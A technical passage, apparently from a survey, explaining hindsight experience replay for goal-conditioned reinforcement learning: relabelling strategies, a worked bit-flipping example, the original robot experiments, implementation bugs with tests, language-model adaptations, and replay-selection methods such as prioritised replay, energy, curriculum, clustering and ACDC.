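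The pseudocode swaps goals when it draws a batch. Andrychowicz and colleagues swapped them when storing transitions, saving each one once with its commanded goal and k more times with hindsight goals. On average, both methods give the learner the same mix of commanded and hindsight goals.

### A 4-bit example

In the bit-flipping puzzle, suppose the string starts at 0000, the commanded goal is 1111, and an untrained agent flips bits 1, 3 and 1, counting from the left. The reward after each flip is 0 if the string matches the goal and −1 otherwise.

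| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 0010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | 0 |

With γ at 0.98, a critic that predicts −50 everywhere fits all three steps perfectly under the commanded goal, so it learns nothing from them. Relabelling the episode with its final state, 0010, as the goal changes the last reward to 0. If reaching the goal ends the episode and the critic is a table that starts at −50, repeated updates give the three recorded actions values of −1.98, −1 and 0 for this goal.

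Those values are correct, but the route is a detour. The two flips of bit 1 cancel out, so flipping bit 3 at the start would have reached 0010 in one move. The true value of that move is 0, but the table still has −50 for it because the agent never tried it from 0000. For now, an agent told to reach 0010 would therefore repeat the detour. Once another episode flips bit 3 from 0000, the critic can learn that the direct route is better. A learner that only imitated the relabelled episode could not compare the routes this way.

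*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adapts HER to symbolic goals and keeps only stretches of an episode that never revisit a state and reach the hindsight goal only at the end. The 4-bit episode meets both conditions because its four states are all different, so filtering out loops would not help here.

The episode also contains no direct information about 1111. A table would learn nothing about that goal, but a network that receives the state and goal as bits can learn to flip a bit that doesn't match, a rule that works for every goal. HER relies on this kind of transfer whenever the agent has never reached the goals it will face. In a report that NeurIPS (2017) published alongside the HER paper, a reviewer made the related point that relabelling should help much less if each goal is a separate symbol with no notion of nearness.

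### Which goals to substitute, and how many

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of picking hindsight goals. The last column shows each one applied to step 2 of the example, where the agent goes from 1000 to 1010.

| Strategy | Source of the hindsight goal | Possible goals for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | 0010 |
| future | a random later state in the same episode | 1010 or 0010 |
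| episode | a random state from anywhere in the same episode | 1000, 1010 or 0010 |
| random | a random state from all of training so far | any string the agent has reached |

For "future", the state the action leads to should count as a later state. Otherwise, no transition in the 4-bit episode could have a reward of 0. *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*, from a widely used open-source library, describes including this state as a difference from other implementations. However, *her_sampler.py*, a copy of the sampler in OpenAI's Baselines library, draws from the same range.

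"Future" gives the learner nearer goals than "final". In a 50-step episode, the hindsight goal for a randomly chosen transition is on average about 13 steps ahead under "future" and 25 under "final". The goal is the next state for about 9% of transitions under "future" and 2% under "final", so more transitions are guaranteed a reward of 0. This probably makes learning easier at first, because the critic can learn accurate short-range values before it has to chain many estimates together.

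The relabelling ratio is k/(k + 1), so k = 1 relabels half of the data, k = 4 relabels 80% and k = 8 relabels 89%. The rest keeps its commanded goals for two reasons. With "future" relabelling alone, the recorded episode always reaches the goal eventually, so the learner would never see an attempt that missed. It would also train only on goals in the region the agent already reaches. For example, an arm that can't lift a block achieves goals only at table height, so if every target is in the air, the relabelled data would include none of the goals it has to reach.

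Another way to add misses is to substitute goals that the agent did not reach. The reviewer who raised the point about transfer also suggested this, perhaps with goals close to the achieved ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that goals near those achieved soon afterwards did no better than "future". Matthews and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2026 when they tuned HER on the survival game Craftax-Classic, as a baseline for their own method, which learns about every goal at once. They compared random goals alone, achieved goals alone, and several mixtures, and the best setting added one random and one achieved goal, each applied to a whole stretch of the trajectory. In their version of the game the agent achieves many goals at every step, so successes are plentiful and misses may be more useful than in the robot tasks.

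### The 2017 experiments

In the bit-flipping test, Andrychowicz and colleagues used a network with 256 hidden units and allowed as many flips as there were bits. DQN with HER solved the puzzle for up to 50 bits, while DQN alone solved it for up to 13. The agent can have visited only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so the network must have learned something close to the general rule.

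*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) used a similar puzzle to test learners that adjust the policy directly from sampled episodes. At 8 bits, these learners found excellent policies without hindsight. One version with hindsight did so more than 400 batches sooner, but its policy got worse with further training. At 16 bits, hindsight gave stable and efficient learning, which the paper presents as confirmation of its importance. Hindsight therefore makes the difference between success and failure only when the puzzle is fairly large.

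DDPG alone failed on pushing, sliding and pick-and-place. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions, trying 11 bonus sizes and four grid widths for counting visits, but the only gain was some progress on sliding. With HER, every goal-picking strategy except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. "Future" with k at 4 or 8 did best on all three tasks and was the only strategy to score nearly perfectly on sliding. Performance fell when k went above 8, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking share of commanded goals.

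Learning was possible but took many episodes. The full training schedule covers at least 160,000 episodes, or 8 million steps. In simulation, this training took about two and a half hours on eight processor cores for pushing and pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

The sliding task was also scored more leniently than the other two. The puck only had to stop within 20 cm of the target, compared with 7 cm for the other tasks, and the targets came from a square 60 cm on a side. A policy that ignored the target and always stopped the puck in the middle of the square would have succeeded about 35% of the time. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the 20 cm was a mistake, because the puck seemed to land much closer in the video. The near-perfect score is still far above 35%, but it does not show that the arm could place the puck precisely.

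For pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues did more than relabel goals. They also recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from it. At first they could not train any policy without this state, but they later found it unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task with every target in the air and no favourable starts, and HER on its own always failed. This fits the reason given above for the shortage of useful goals, since relabelling cannot produce a goal in the air if the arm never lifts the box. Targets on the table give the agent something it can learn first, and it may then grasp the box by accident while handling it.

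HER also helped when the target was the same in every episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that learning was faster still with varied targets, and they advise training on many goals even if only one matters. The reviewer who had suggested adding missed goals doubted this comparison, because the two setups were scored on different goals and the single target might have been a hard one. The advice is plausible, since varied commands push the agent into more varied situations, but the experiment isn't enough to confirm it. Varied commands are not always necessary. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), an agent that received one goal image and no rewards learned to move its hand, then push a block, pick it up and finally put it in the correct bin. It was commanded to reach only that goal, but it used the contrastive method described earlier, so its critic still trained on many of the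 states it reached.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical Fetch robot without further training. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy was not robust to small errors in the estimated position of the box, because in simulation it had always received the exact position. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors added to its observations (a standard deviation of 1 cm), it succeeded in 5 of 5. The explanation is sensible, but there were only ten trials. If the added noise had made no difference and three of the ten were going to fail anyway, all three failures would have fallen in the first five about one time in 12.

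The physical test was also limited, because the policy could not react if the real box slipped. A separate network estimated the box's position from the robot's camera at the start of each trial. The policy then ran in the simulator from that position, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles.

### Implementation choices and hidden errors

Most recent code relabels transitions when it draws them, which saves memory. A buffer that holds a million transitions has room for 20,000 50-step episodes. If the program also stores four relabelled copies of each transition, the same buffer has room for only 4,000. Relabelling at sampling time also gives a transition a new hindsight goal each time the program draws it. However, the program has to keep track of where each episode begins and ends.

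The same k can give different relabelling rates in different libraries. OpenAI's sampler and Stable Baselines3 both relabel a share of 1 − 1/(k + 1), as in the original method. Tianshou's HER code uses 1 − 1/k, so it relabels 75% of episodes at k = 4 instead of 80%. The difference is larger at k = 1, where Tianshou relabels nothing and the other two relabel half of the data.

The new reward has to be computed from the state after the action. In the 4-bit example, the states before the three actions are 0000, 1000 and 1010. None of them matches the goal 0010, so rewards computed from them would all be −1, and the relabelled episode would be as uninformative as the original. In a robot task, the 5 cm tolerance can make this mistake hard to notice, because the block is often within range both before and after the step.

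The reward may also contain terms that don't depend on the goal, and relabelling must preserve them. Andrychowicz and colleagues added one such term, a penalty for overlapping objects, to the pushing task after the agent discovered that it could press the box into the simulated table so that contact forces pushed it out onto the target. The current Fetch environments, documented in Farama's *Multi-goal API*, let the program store the information needed for such terms with each step and pass it to the reward function along with any goal.

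Termination flags are easier to get wrong. When a transition's flag marks the end of an episode, the learner leaves the value of the next state out of the target. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the episode ends there. A transition that reaches its commanded goal is flagged as terminal, so its target is 1. If the program relabels a transition from the middle of an episode with the state it leads to, that transition also reaches its goal, but its stored flag is non-terminal. If the program reuses that flag, it adds the discounted value of the next state, and the target can grow towards 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.98. The critic then receives conflicting targets for reaching a goal, and the relabelled ones reward the agent for staying at the goal or returning to it.

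The Stable Baselines3 code reuses the stored flags. This causes no trouble in the Fetch tasks, where reaching the goal never ends an episode, but it can in tasks that end when the goal is reached. *Rethink q-computation of SAC in respect to Goal Replay*, an issue report for a project that uses the off-policy method soft actor-critic (SAC), describes this problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the same discount to every transition, including the last one in an episode. They also clipped the critic's targets to between −1/(1 − γ) and 0, the lowest and highest returns possible under their reward.

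The opposite error can occur with the "episode" and "random" strategies. If an episode ended because the agent reached its commanded goal, the last transition has a flag. That flag should be removed if the transition is relabelled with a goal it did not reach. If the flag remains and each step gives a reward of −1, the critic learns a value of −1, as though the agent were one step from the new goal. The "future" strategy avoids this error because it can relabel the last transition only with the state that transition reaches.

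Farama's interface has a function that recomputes the termination flag for any goal. A fall or crash should still end the episode whatever the new goal is. When an episode stops at a time limit, the learner should still add the value of the next state because the task could have continued, as Farama's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

Errors at episode boundaries are harder to notice. Once a buffer is full, new episodes overwrite old ones, and the transitions stored after a given step may belong to a different attempt. Stable Baselines3 records the start and length of every episode and stops using an old episode as soon as new data overwrites part of it. If a program takes a hindsight goal from the wrong episode but recomputes the reward, the transition is still valid, because the goal doesn't affect how the block moves. The only effect is that the "future" strategy becomes more like "random",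 which did worst in 2017. The error does more harm to a learner that assumes the recorded actions led to the new goal, as imitation learning does.

Some learners add up the rewards from several consecutive steps before using the critic's estimate, so all of those rewards must refer to the same goal. Tianshou ensures this by temporarily rewriting the goal and rewards for the whole episode.

A program can also fail to relabel anything without crashing. The GitHub issue *Bug in HER replay pool (and multi goal setup not finished)* (jendelel, 2019) reports code that replaced each set of goals with data from the same original batch. The arrays had the right shape, so they passed the code's shape check. The tests for this part of the library were already failing for other reasons, so they didn't reveal the bug. The maintainer confirmed the bug.

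Simple tests can catch all of these errors before training starts:

| Error | Test |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't replace the goals | Give every commanded goal a value the agent can't achieve, and check that a share of about k/(k + 1) changes |
| The reward uses the state before the action | Relabel every transition with φ(s′), and check that every step earns the reward for success |
| Relabelling drops a goal-independent penalty | Relabel a step that incurred the penalty, and check that the penalty remains |
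| The critic's two inputs, s and s′, have different goals | Compare the goals attached to s and s′ throughout a batch |
| The termination flag is out of date | In a task that ends on arrival, relabel one step with a goal it reaches and one with a goal it misses, and check that only the first has a flag |
| A time limit counts as termination | Let an episode run out of time, and check that the last target includes the value of the next state |
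| The hindsight goal comes from another episode | Put an episode number and step number in the achieved goal of a test environment, and check both after relabelling |
| Rewards in a multi-step sum use different goals | Recompute the sum by hand for one short episode, such as the 4-bit one |

### When no one can write φ

HER needs a known φ and a reward that the program can compute for any goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues considered this a mild requirement. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the 20 cm tolerance liked the method but worried that it was "rarely applicable" without much insight into the task. The reviewer's example was a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. The designer would probably have to supply intermediate goals for walking to the ball, touching it with a foot and aiming. The benefit might then come from the choice of intermediate goals, and potential-based shaping,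 which the HER paper did not test, could perhaps use them equally well.

As the example shows, relabelling can't teach a robot to kick a ball if φ is the ball's position and the robot never touches the ball, because every step achieves the same goal. Pick-and-place with every target in the air failed for much the same reason. But φ has been easier to obtain than the reviewer expected, because simulators report object positions and offline methods can use the whole state as the goal, with the drawbacks described earlier. *Off-Context GRPO*, a 2026 paper on training language models to reason, calls HER "the canonical sparse-reward technique" and lists several adaptations to language.

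In these newer uses the goal is a written instruction, and no formula gives the instruction that an attempt happened to satisfy. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to summarise what a failed software agent found and write a request that the record of its attempt satisfies. A different model checks the match. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a price limit may compare seven suppliers correctly but find none below the limit and one just above it. Its work would be a good answer to a request with a higher limit.

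Ding applied this to 3,000 failed attempts at web tasks, accepted 71.5% of them, and spent $2.98 on the relabelling. Human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct, compared with 94.1% when a single model checked them. Ding then trained models to imitate the relabelled attempts along with the successful ones. On web tasks outside the training data, these models scored 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than models trained on successes alone. Because they learn by imitation, they can copy detours like the one in the 4-bit example, although the procedure discards attempts with serious reasoning errors. A loophole in the published algorithm also lets it accept a request without consulting the second model when the first rates it slightly below the required confidence.

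Robots that follow written instructions pose the same problem. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They train it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same instruction and so gives no learning signal when every attempt fails. When a group does badly, a vision-language model describes what the robot accomplished in a video of one failed attempt. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put some tape there, the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl. The vision-language model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction.

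The vision-language model receives a list of the objects in the scene. It can answer that the robot accomplished nothing, or give half credit when the outcome is unclear. Removing any of these safeguards reduced the benefit. Training also uses the original instruction, with its own success reward, so the commanded task still influences learning, as in HER.

On simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations, the method needed about 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached in about 30. It also did better than GRPO with progress scores from Robometer, the learned reward model discussed earlier. On a simulated task of closing a microwave, the starting policy never succeeded. GRPO alone stayed at zero, while relabelling brought success to 60% after 60 training steps. Some useful failures were relabelled as tasks such as pulling the microwave door open, which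 is the opposite of the original task but involves the same door. On a physical arm, Xu and colleagues raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

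## Selecting what to replay from the buffer

A replay buffer of 20,000 episodes, each 50 steps long, allows 25.5 million pairings of a transition with a goal achieved at that step or later in the same episode. A training batch uses a few hundred of these pairings. HER picks them at random, and a series of methods since 2018 has been designed to pick more useful ones.

### Three draws

The program builds a relabelled example by drawing an episode, a transition within it and a hindsight goal. HER draws each uniformly, although its "future" strategy limits the goal to those achieved from that step on. A selection rule changes the probabilities in at least one of these draws.

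Even with uniform draws, some pairings of a transition with a hindsight goal are more likely than others. In a 50-step episode, the first transition has 50 possible hindsight goals and the last has one, so the last transition's only pairing comes up 50 times as often as any one of the first transition's pairings. Each transition in a 10-step episode also comes up five times as often as one in a 50-step episode.

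The sampling probabilities matter because no network fits every combination of state, action and goal perfectly. Training reduces the critic's average error over the examples in its batches, so the choice of examples determines where the critic is accurate. This also affects the actor, which learns from the critic.

Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that HER already provides a rough curriculum, since early episodes reach easy goals and later ones reach harder goals. But the buffer keeps old episodes for a long time, so easy goals stay common in training batches after the agent has mastered them.

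### Replaying large errors

The best-known selection rule is older than HER. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replay a transition more often when the critic is more wrong about it. They measure this with the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target from the Bellman equation. With goals included, it is

δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g),

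where a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. The priority p_i of transition i is the size of its error plus a tiny constant that keeps it above zero. The probability of drawing the transition is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

Setting α to 0 gives uniform replay, and setting it to 1 makes the probability proportional to the priority. To correct for the uneven draw, the program multiplies each update by an importance weight,

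w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions, and then divides all the weights by the largest one. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training.

Suppose the buffer contains three transitions with errors of 8, 1 and 0.125:

| Size of error | Probability (α = 0.6) | Weight (β = 0.4) | Weight (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73% | 0.37 | 0.08 |
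| 1 | 21% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.125 | 6% | 1 | 1 |

A transition's influence on the average update is its probability times its weight. At β = 0.4, the three transitions have 59%, 28% and 13% of the total influence. At β = 1, their shares are equal, as under uniform replay. Training still proceeds differently at β = 1, because the program takes many small steps on the transition with the large error, where uniform replay would take a few big ones. Big steps are risky with a neural network because the gradient is reliable only near the current parameters.

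Without the correction, the critic can converge to the wrong values. Suppose a shot puts the puck on the target 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the correct value is 0.1. Hits produce larger prediction errors than misses, so the program replays them more often. With α = 0.6, the estimate q stops moving when 0.1(1 − q)^1.6 = 0.9q^1.6, which gives q ≈ 0.2, twice the correct value, and more data would not fix this error.

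*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) explains that sampling in direct proportion to the stored errors would lead to overfitting, and that α softens the extremes. Stored errors also go out of date, because the program recomputes a transition's error only when it replays that transition. In the 4-bit puzzle, with 0010 as the hindsight goal and a critic that predicts −50 everywhere, the three steps have errors of 0, 0 and 50. Once the critic has learned the third step, the true error of the second rises to 49, but its stored error is still 0, so the program may not replay it for a long time. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the priority of a transition when replaying the one after it produces a large update.

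On 57 Atari games, prioritised replay made a strong learner learn about twice as fast and raised its median score from 111% to 128%, where 100% is human level. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same formula to train language models.

Combining prioritised replay with HER has given mixed results. Zhao and Tresp (2018), in *Energy-Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization*, computed each transition's error for a randomly chosen hindsight goal. This changed final success by at most 1.4 percentage points across four robot tasks, and increased training time on the hand tasks from about 8 hours to about 80. Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, found a clear benefit on pushing, where HER reached 95% success in 515,000 steps with prioritised replay and 925,000 without it.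 One weakness of the combination is that a transition's error depends on the goal. The stored error was computed for one goal, but the transition is usually paired with another the next time it is drawn.

### Work done on the object

Zhao and Tresp's own rule scores whole episodes and doesn't use the critic. It assumes that harder tasks take more work from the robot, a rationale that *Contact Energy Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization* (2023) repeats. With the object's mass and moments of inertia set to 1, its energy at each step is

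E = 9.81z + ½v² + ½ω²,

where z is its height in metres, v its speed and ω its rate of rotation. An episode's score is the sum of all the step-to-step increases in E, with a cap on each one. Decreases count as zero. The program draws episodes in proportion to their scores, then draws the transition and the goal uniformly.

Lifting a block by 20 cm scores about 1.96, and setting it moving across the table at 25 cm a second scores about 0.03. If one episode in a hundred lifts the block and the rest push it once, lifts make up 39% of the sampled episodes. That should help with pick-and-place, where lifting is the rare skill. The score is a poorer measure of work in a pushing task. A long, steady push scores no more than a short nudge at the same speed, because the robot's extra effort goes into overcoming friction. A jerky push scores again every time the block speeds up.

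An episode in which the block never moves scores zero, so the program never replays it. Suppose a grasp lifts the block one time in ten and otherwise leaves it untouched. The replayed data would then contain only the successes, and the critic would overestimate the grasp's value because the replay rule has no importance weights to correct the bias. This bias can't arise in a deterministic simulator if the state includes everything that affects the outcome, but it could on a real robot.

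In Zhao and Tresp's tests, replaying high-energy episodes more often raised final success from 93.8% to 94.8% on pick-and-place and by 4.2 to 5.3 percentage points on three hand tasks. On pick-and-place, this method matched HER's final success with about half as many training samples. Training took about as long as with HER, because the program computes each episode's energy only once. Zhao and Tresp also found a correlation of about 0.6 between an episode's energy and its TD error, which they take as proof that high-energy episodes are more valuable. This is weak support, since selecting by TD error brought almost no gain in the same experiments.

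### Varied goals first, close goals later

Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum-guided Hindsight Experience Replay*, choose a whole batch of hindsight goals together. From a pool B of candidates, the program looks for the batch A that maximises

F(A) = λ Σ_{i∈A} sim(g_i, g) + Σ_{j∈B} max_{i∈A} sim(g_i, g_j).

Here g_i is the achieved goal of candidate i, g is the commanded goal, and sim is a similarity that falls with distance. The first sum is larger when the goals in the batch are closer to the commanded goal. The second favours variety, because it is large when every candidate in the pool has a similar goal in the batch. Suppose nine candidates lie near the block's starting point and one lies across the table. Once the batch contains one of the nine, adding another barely raises the second sum, so the lone goal is the better choice.

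Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so the program adds goals one at a time, choosing the best from a new random subset at each step. The weight λ starts small and grows by a fixed percentage every episode, which moves the emphasis from variety to closeness. Fang and colleagues argue that an untrained agent reaches few goals near the commanded ones anyway. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes the same order, although some later papers reverse it.

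Late in training, selecting by closeness favours attempts that almost succeeded, so commanded goals that the agent still misses badly get little replay.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity-based Trajectory and Goal Selection with Hindsight Experience Replay*, select both trajectories and goals for variety. They measure variety with a determinantal point process, a random sampling method that is more likely to draw sets of dissimilar items. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix, which is zero if two items are identical.

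To score an episode, the program scales each achieved goal to length 1 and, for each consecutive pair, computes the determinant of their matrix of dot products. This equals 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two goals. The episode's score is the sum over all pairs. If the block is a metre from the origin and moves sideways by 1 cm in a step, that step adds about 0.0001 to the score. A 2 cm move adds four times as much, and a move directly towards or away from the origin adds nothing. The score is therefore close to a sum of squared speeds. A block that rattles between two spots can outscore one that slowly crosses the table, so the score is a poor measure of how many different places the block visited.

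The second use matches the name more closely. The program draws 100 episodes by score and takes one relabelled transition from each. It then draws a batch of 64 from these transitions, favouring sets with widely spread goals. The method had the best or joint best final success rate on all five tasks tested (two Fetch tasks and three hand tasks), but it never led the energy rule by more than 3 percentage points.

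### An error for every hindsight goal

Luu and Yoo's Hindsight Goal Ranking addresses the mismatch between stored errors and changing goals by storing an error for every pairing of a transition and a later goal. A 50-step episode has 1,275 such pairings. The method first draws an episode with probability proportional to its average error raised to the power α, then draws a pairing from that episode with probability proportional to the pairing's own error raised to a second power, α′. It multiplies two importance weights, one for each draw.

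Hindsight Goal Ranking did better than HER on every Fetch task. It reached 95% success in 190,000 steps on pushing and 335,000 on pick-and-place, compared with 925,000 and 1.18 million for HER. But the energy rule needed only 225,000 and 340,000 steps, and it trained in about a third of the time Hindsight Goal Ranking took. The errors that Hindsight Goal Ranking stores must also be badly out of date. A full buffer of a million transitions contains 25.5 million pairings, and each batch recomputes 256 of them, so refreshing every pairing once would take about 100,000 batches.

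Luu and Yoo tested the two draws separately:

| Selection by error | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| Episode only | 71.7% | 70.1% |
| Goal only | 89.7% | 43.3% |
| Both | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Choosing the goal matters more on pushing, while choosing the episode matters more on pick-and-place. This may be because useful episodes are rare when the arm must lift the block, whereas most pushes move it somewhere. The comparison has a flaw. Luu and Yoo say the pushing figures come from one million steps, but they report 93% success for HER by then in their main results, so the figures probably come from earlier in training.

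### Episodes that end near failed goals

In *Clustering-based Failed goal Aware Hindsight Experience Replay*, Kim et al. (2024) replay past episodes that ended near goals the agent has recently failed to reach. The method collects 150 commanded goals that the agent recently missed and groups them into eight clusters. It assigns every stored episode to the cluster nearest its final achieved goal and draws the same number of episodes from each cluster. Regions with many failures contain more cluster centres and so get more replay. After a failure, the published pseudocode stores the last achieved goal, but the text describes storing the commanded goal, so this line is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

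With clustering, success on pick-and-place rose from 92.0% to 97.0%, but training took 112 minutes, compared with 94 for HER. Success on pushing stayed at 99.3%, but training converged in 75 epochs (rounds of training between tests) instead of 125. On a sliding task with distant targets, success rose from 14% to 37%, though results varied widely between runs. Adding the energy rule to the clustering lowered pick-and-place success to 95.6%, so combining two helpful rules doesn't always improve results.

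The failed goals are essential. When Kim et al. clustered the achieved goals instead, success on pick-and-place fell to 55.7%, far below HER. This happened because the method draws equally from every cluster, regardless of size. A cluster with 1% of the episodes supplies 12.5% of the draws, so each of its episodes is replayed 12.5 times as often as under uniform replay, whether or not it is useful.

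### ACDC

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, combine variety and closeness in a score for each episode τ,

F(τ) = d + λq.

Here d is Dai and colleagues' episode score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the buffer, and q is exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance between the final achieved goal and the commanded one, and σ is 0.2. In the Fetch tasks, which measure distance in metres, q is 0.97 for a miss of 5 cm, 0.61 for 20 cm and 0.14 for 40 cm.

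The weight follows the schedule λ = 0.1 × (1 + η)^t, where t measures training progress. The rate η is 0.005 while success is low, 0.01 in the middle range and 0.02 when success is high, with smoothing between them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploration to exploitation. If t counts epochs, however, λ reaches only 0.16, 0.27 or 0.72 after 100 epochs at the three rates, so variety can still add more to the score than reaching the goal exactly.

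ACDC uses a second network to choose episodes, rather than drawing them in proportion to F. The network's input is λ and five achieved goals spaced evenly through the episode. Training makes its output vectors longer for high-scoring episodes than for low-scoring ones, and the program draws episodes in proportion to this length. On the hand tasks, the full method did better than using the score without the second network.

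Wang and colleagues compared ACDC with nine other methods on six tasks, using five random seeds and 100 epochs of 1,000 episodes. These are the success rates for HER and the selection rules, averaged over the last 20 epochs:

| Task | HER | Energy | Curriculum | Diversity | Clustering | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pick-and-place | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
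| BlockFull | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| EggFull | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| PenRotate | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| HandReach | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

They also report time-to-threshold, the number of epochs before the success rate first reaches a chosen level. A dash means the method never reached that level.

| Task (threshold) | HER | Energy | Curriculum | Diversity | ACDC |
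|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (0.95) | 25 | 18 | 60 | 14 | 8 |
| Pick-and-place (0.90) | 35 | 85 | 42 | 40 | 18 |
| BlockFull (0.20) | – | – | – | – | 75 |
| EggFull (0.30) | – | – | 63 | 78 | 23 |
| PenRotate (0.20) | 32 | 43 | 40 | 22 | 15 |
| HandReach (0.50) | 65 | – | – | 35 | 5 |

Time-to-threshold can distinguish methods that have similar final success rates. All the methods end up near 1 on pushing, but ACDC reaches 0.95 in 8,000 episodes and HER takes 25,000. However, the measure counts the first crossing even if success falls again. HER reached 0.90 on pick-and-place at epoch 35 but averaged only 0.88 at the end. Small tests also make it more likely that an agent crosses the threshold by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 15%, a test of 20 episodes will show 20% or more about a third of the time.

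ACDC ranks first or ties for first on every task, but the order of the other rules varies by task. The curriculum rule is second on pick-and-place and EggFull, but scores about half as high as HER on HandReach. The energy rule helps on pick-and-place and PenRotate and does worse than HER on the remaining hand tasks. HandReach, the fingertip task, has no object to do work on, so it is unclear what the energy rule measured there. Luu and Yoo left the energy rule out of their reaching task because it was unsupported there.

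The ranking also depends on who ran the experiment. For ACDC, Wang and colleagues ran the other rules themselves, and several did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. Kim et al. found that clustering raised pick-and-place success 5 points above HER, but in the ACDC tests it was 10 points below HER. Luu and Yoo found that the energy rule reached 95% success on pick-and-place more than three times as fast as HER, but in the ACDC tests it took more than twice as long as HER to reach 90%. Different settings and numbers of parallel workers may explain some of these gaps. Kim et al. also tried to reproduce recent HER variants and could not get consistent results without stable public code. The diversity rule probably got a fair test, because Dai, Liu and Ren co-wrote both the paper that introduced it and ACDC.

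ACDC's results also vary between experiments in the same paper. It scored 0.69 on EggFull and 0.25 on BlockFull in the main comparison, but 0.53 and 0.12 in a separate experiment. Both EggFull scores are well above HER's 0.22. However, Zhao and Tresp reported 76% for plain HER on an egg task that also specified position and rotation, after 200 epochs with more processors. ACDC therefore seems to speed up learning on the egg task, but the comparison doesn't show that it can do something HER can't.

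### Separate batches for the actor and the critic

All of these rules train the actor and the critic on the same batch. Zhang and Mason (2026), in *D-SPEAR*, argue that this causes instability. Transitions with large errors are useful for training the critic because its estimates are wrong there, but the actor improves by following the critic's gradient, which is least reliable on those transitions.

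D-SPEAR draws separate batches for the critic and the actor from one buffer. It picks critic examples with probability proportional to the size of their error, and actor examples with probability inversely proportional to it. For the errors of 8, 1 and 0.125 used earlier, the critic's probabilities are 88%, 11% and 1%, and the actor's are 1%, 11% and 88%. Between half and all of each batch is instead drawn uniformly. This uniform share shrinks as the error sizes become more uneven, and it reaches its minimum of one half when their standard deviation is 0.5 times their mean. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation of their sizes is 0.76 times the mean, so in practice the uniform share may nearly always be one half.

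Zhang and Mason tested D-SPEAR on lifting a block and opening a door in simulation. The average return was 305 on lifting and 210 on the door, compared with 165 and 164 for the best of three standard learners. Removing either specialised draw made training less stable. The experiments used shaped rewards and no relabelling, and didn't include ordinary prioritised replay. D-SPEAR builds on soft actor-critic but also uses a loss function less sensitive to large errors, so the improvement may not be due to the sampling alone.

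Low error may be a poor basis for choosing what to replay when reward is sparse. A critic that predicts −50 everywhere has no error on failed steps, so early in training, sampling that favours low-error transitions would favour these steps over the rare successes.

### Signs of over-selection

Any selection rule can draw its most probable episodes too often. A quick check is to compute the effective number of episodes, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of drawing each episode. Under uniform replay, a buffer of 20,000 episodes has an effective number of 20,000. In the energy example above, where 1% of episodes lift the block, the effective number drops to about 1,300.

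Goal coverage should be checked separately, because 1,300 episodes could still include goals from every part of the table. The simplest method is to divide the goal space into cells and count how many contain a goal from a few hundred batches, with separate counts for commanded and hindsight goals. If either count falls while the agent's own episodes still reach as many cells as before, the selection rule is causing the drop.

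The critic may also become accurate only on the episodes the selection rule favours. TD error alone can't reveal this, since a critic that predicts −50 everywhere can have zero TD error. A better test is to run fresh episodes, with commanded goals drawn from the same distribution as in use, and compare the critic's predictions with the returns the agent earned. The comparison must allow for steps cut off by the time limit. Splitting these episodes into those the rule would score high and those it would score low shows whether the critic has gained accuracy on one group by losing it on the other.

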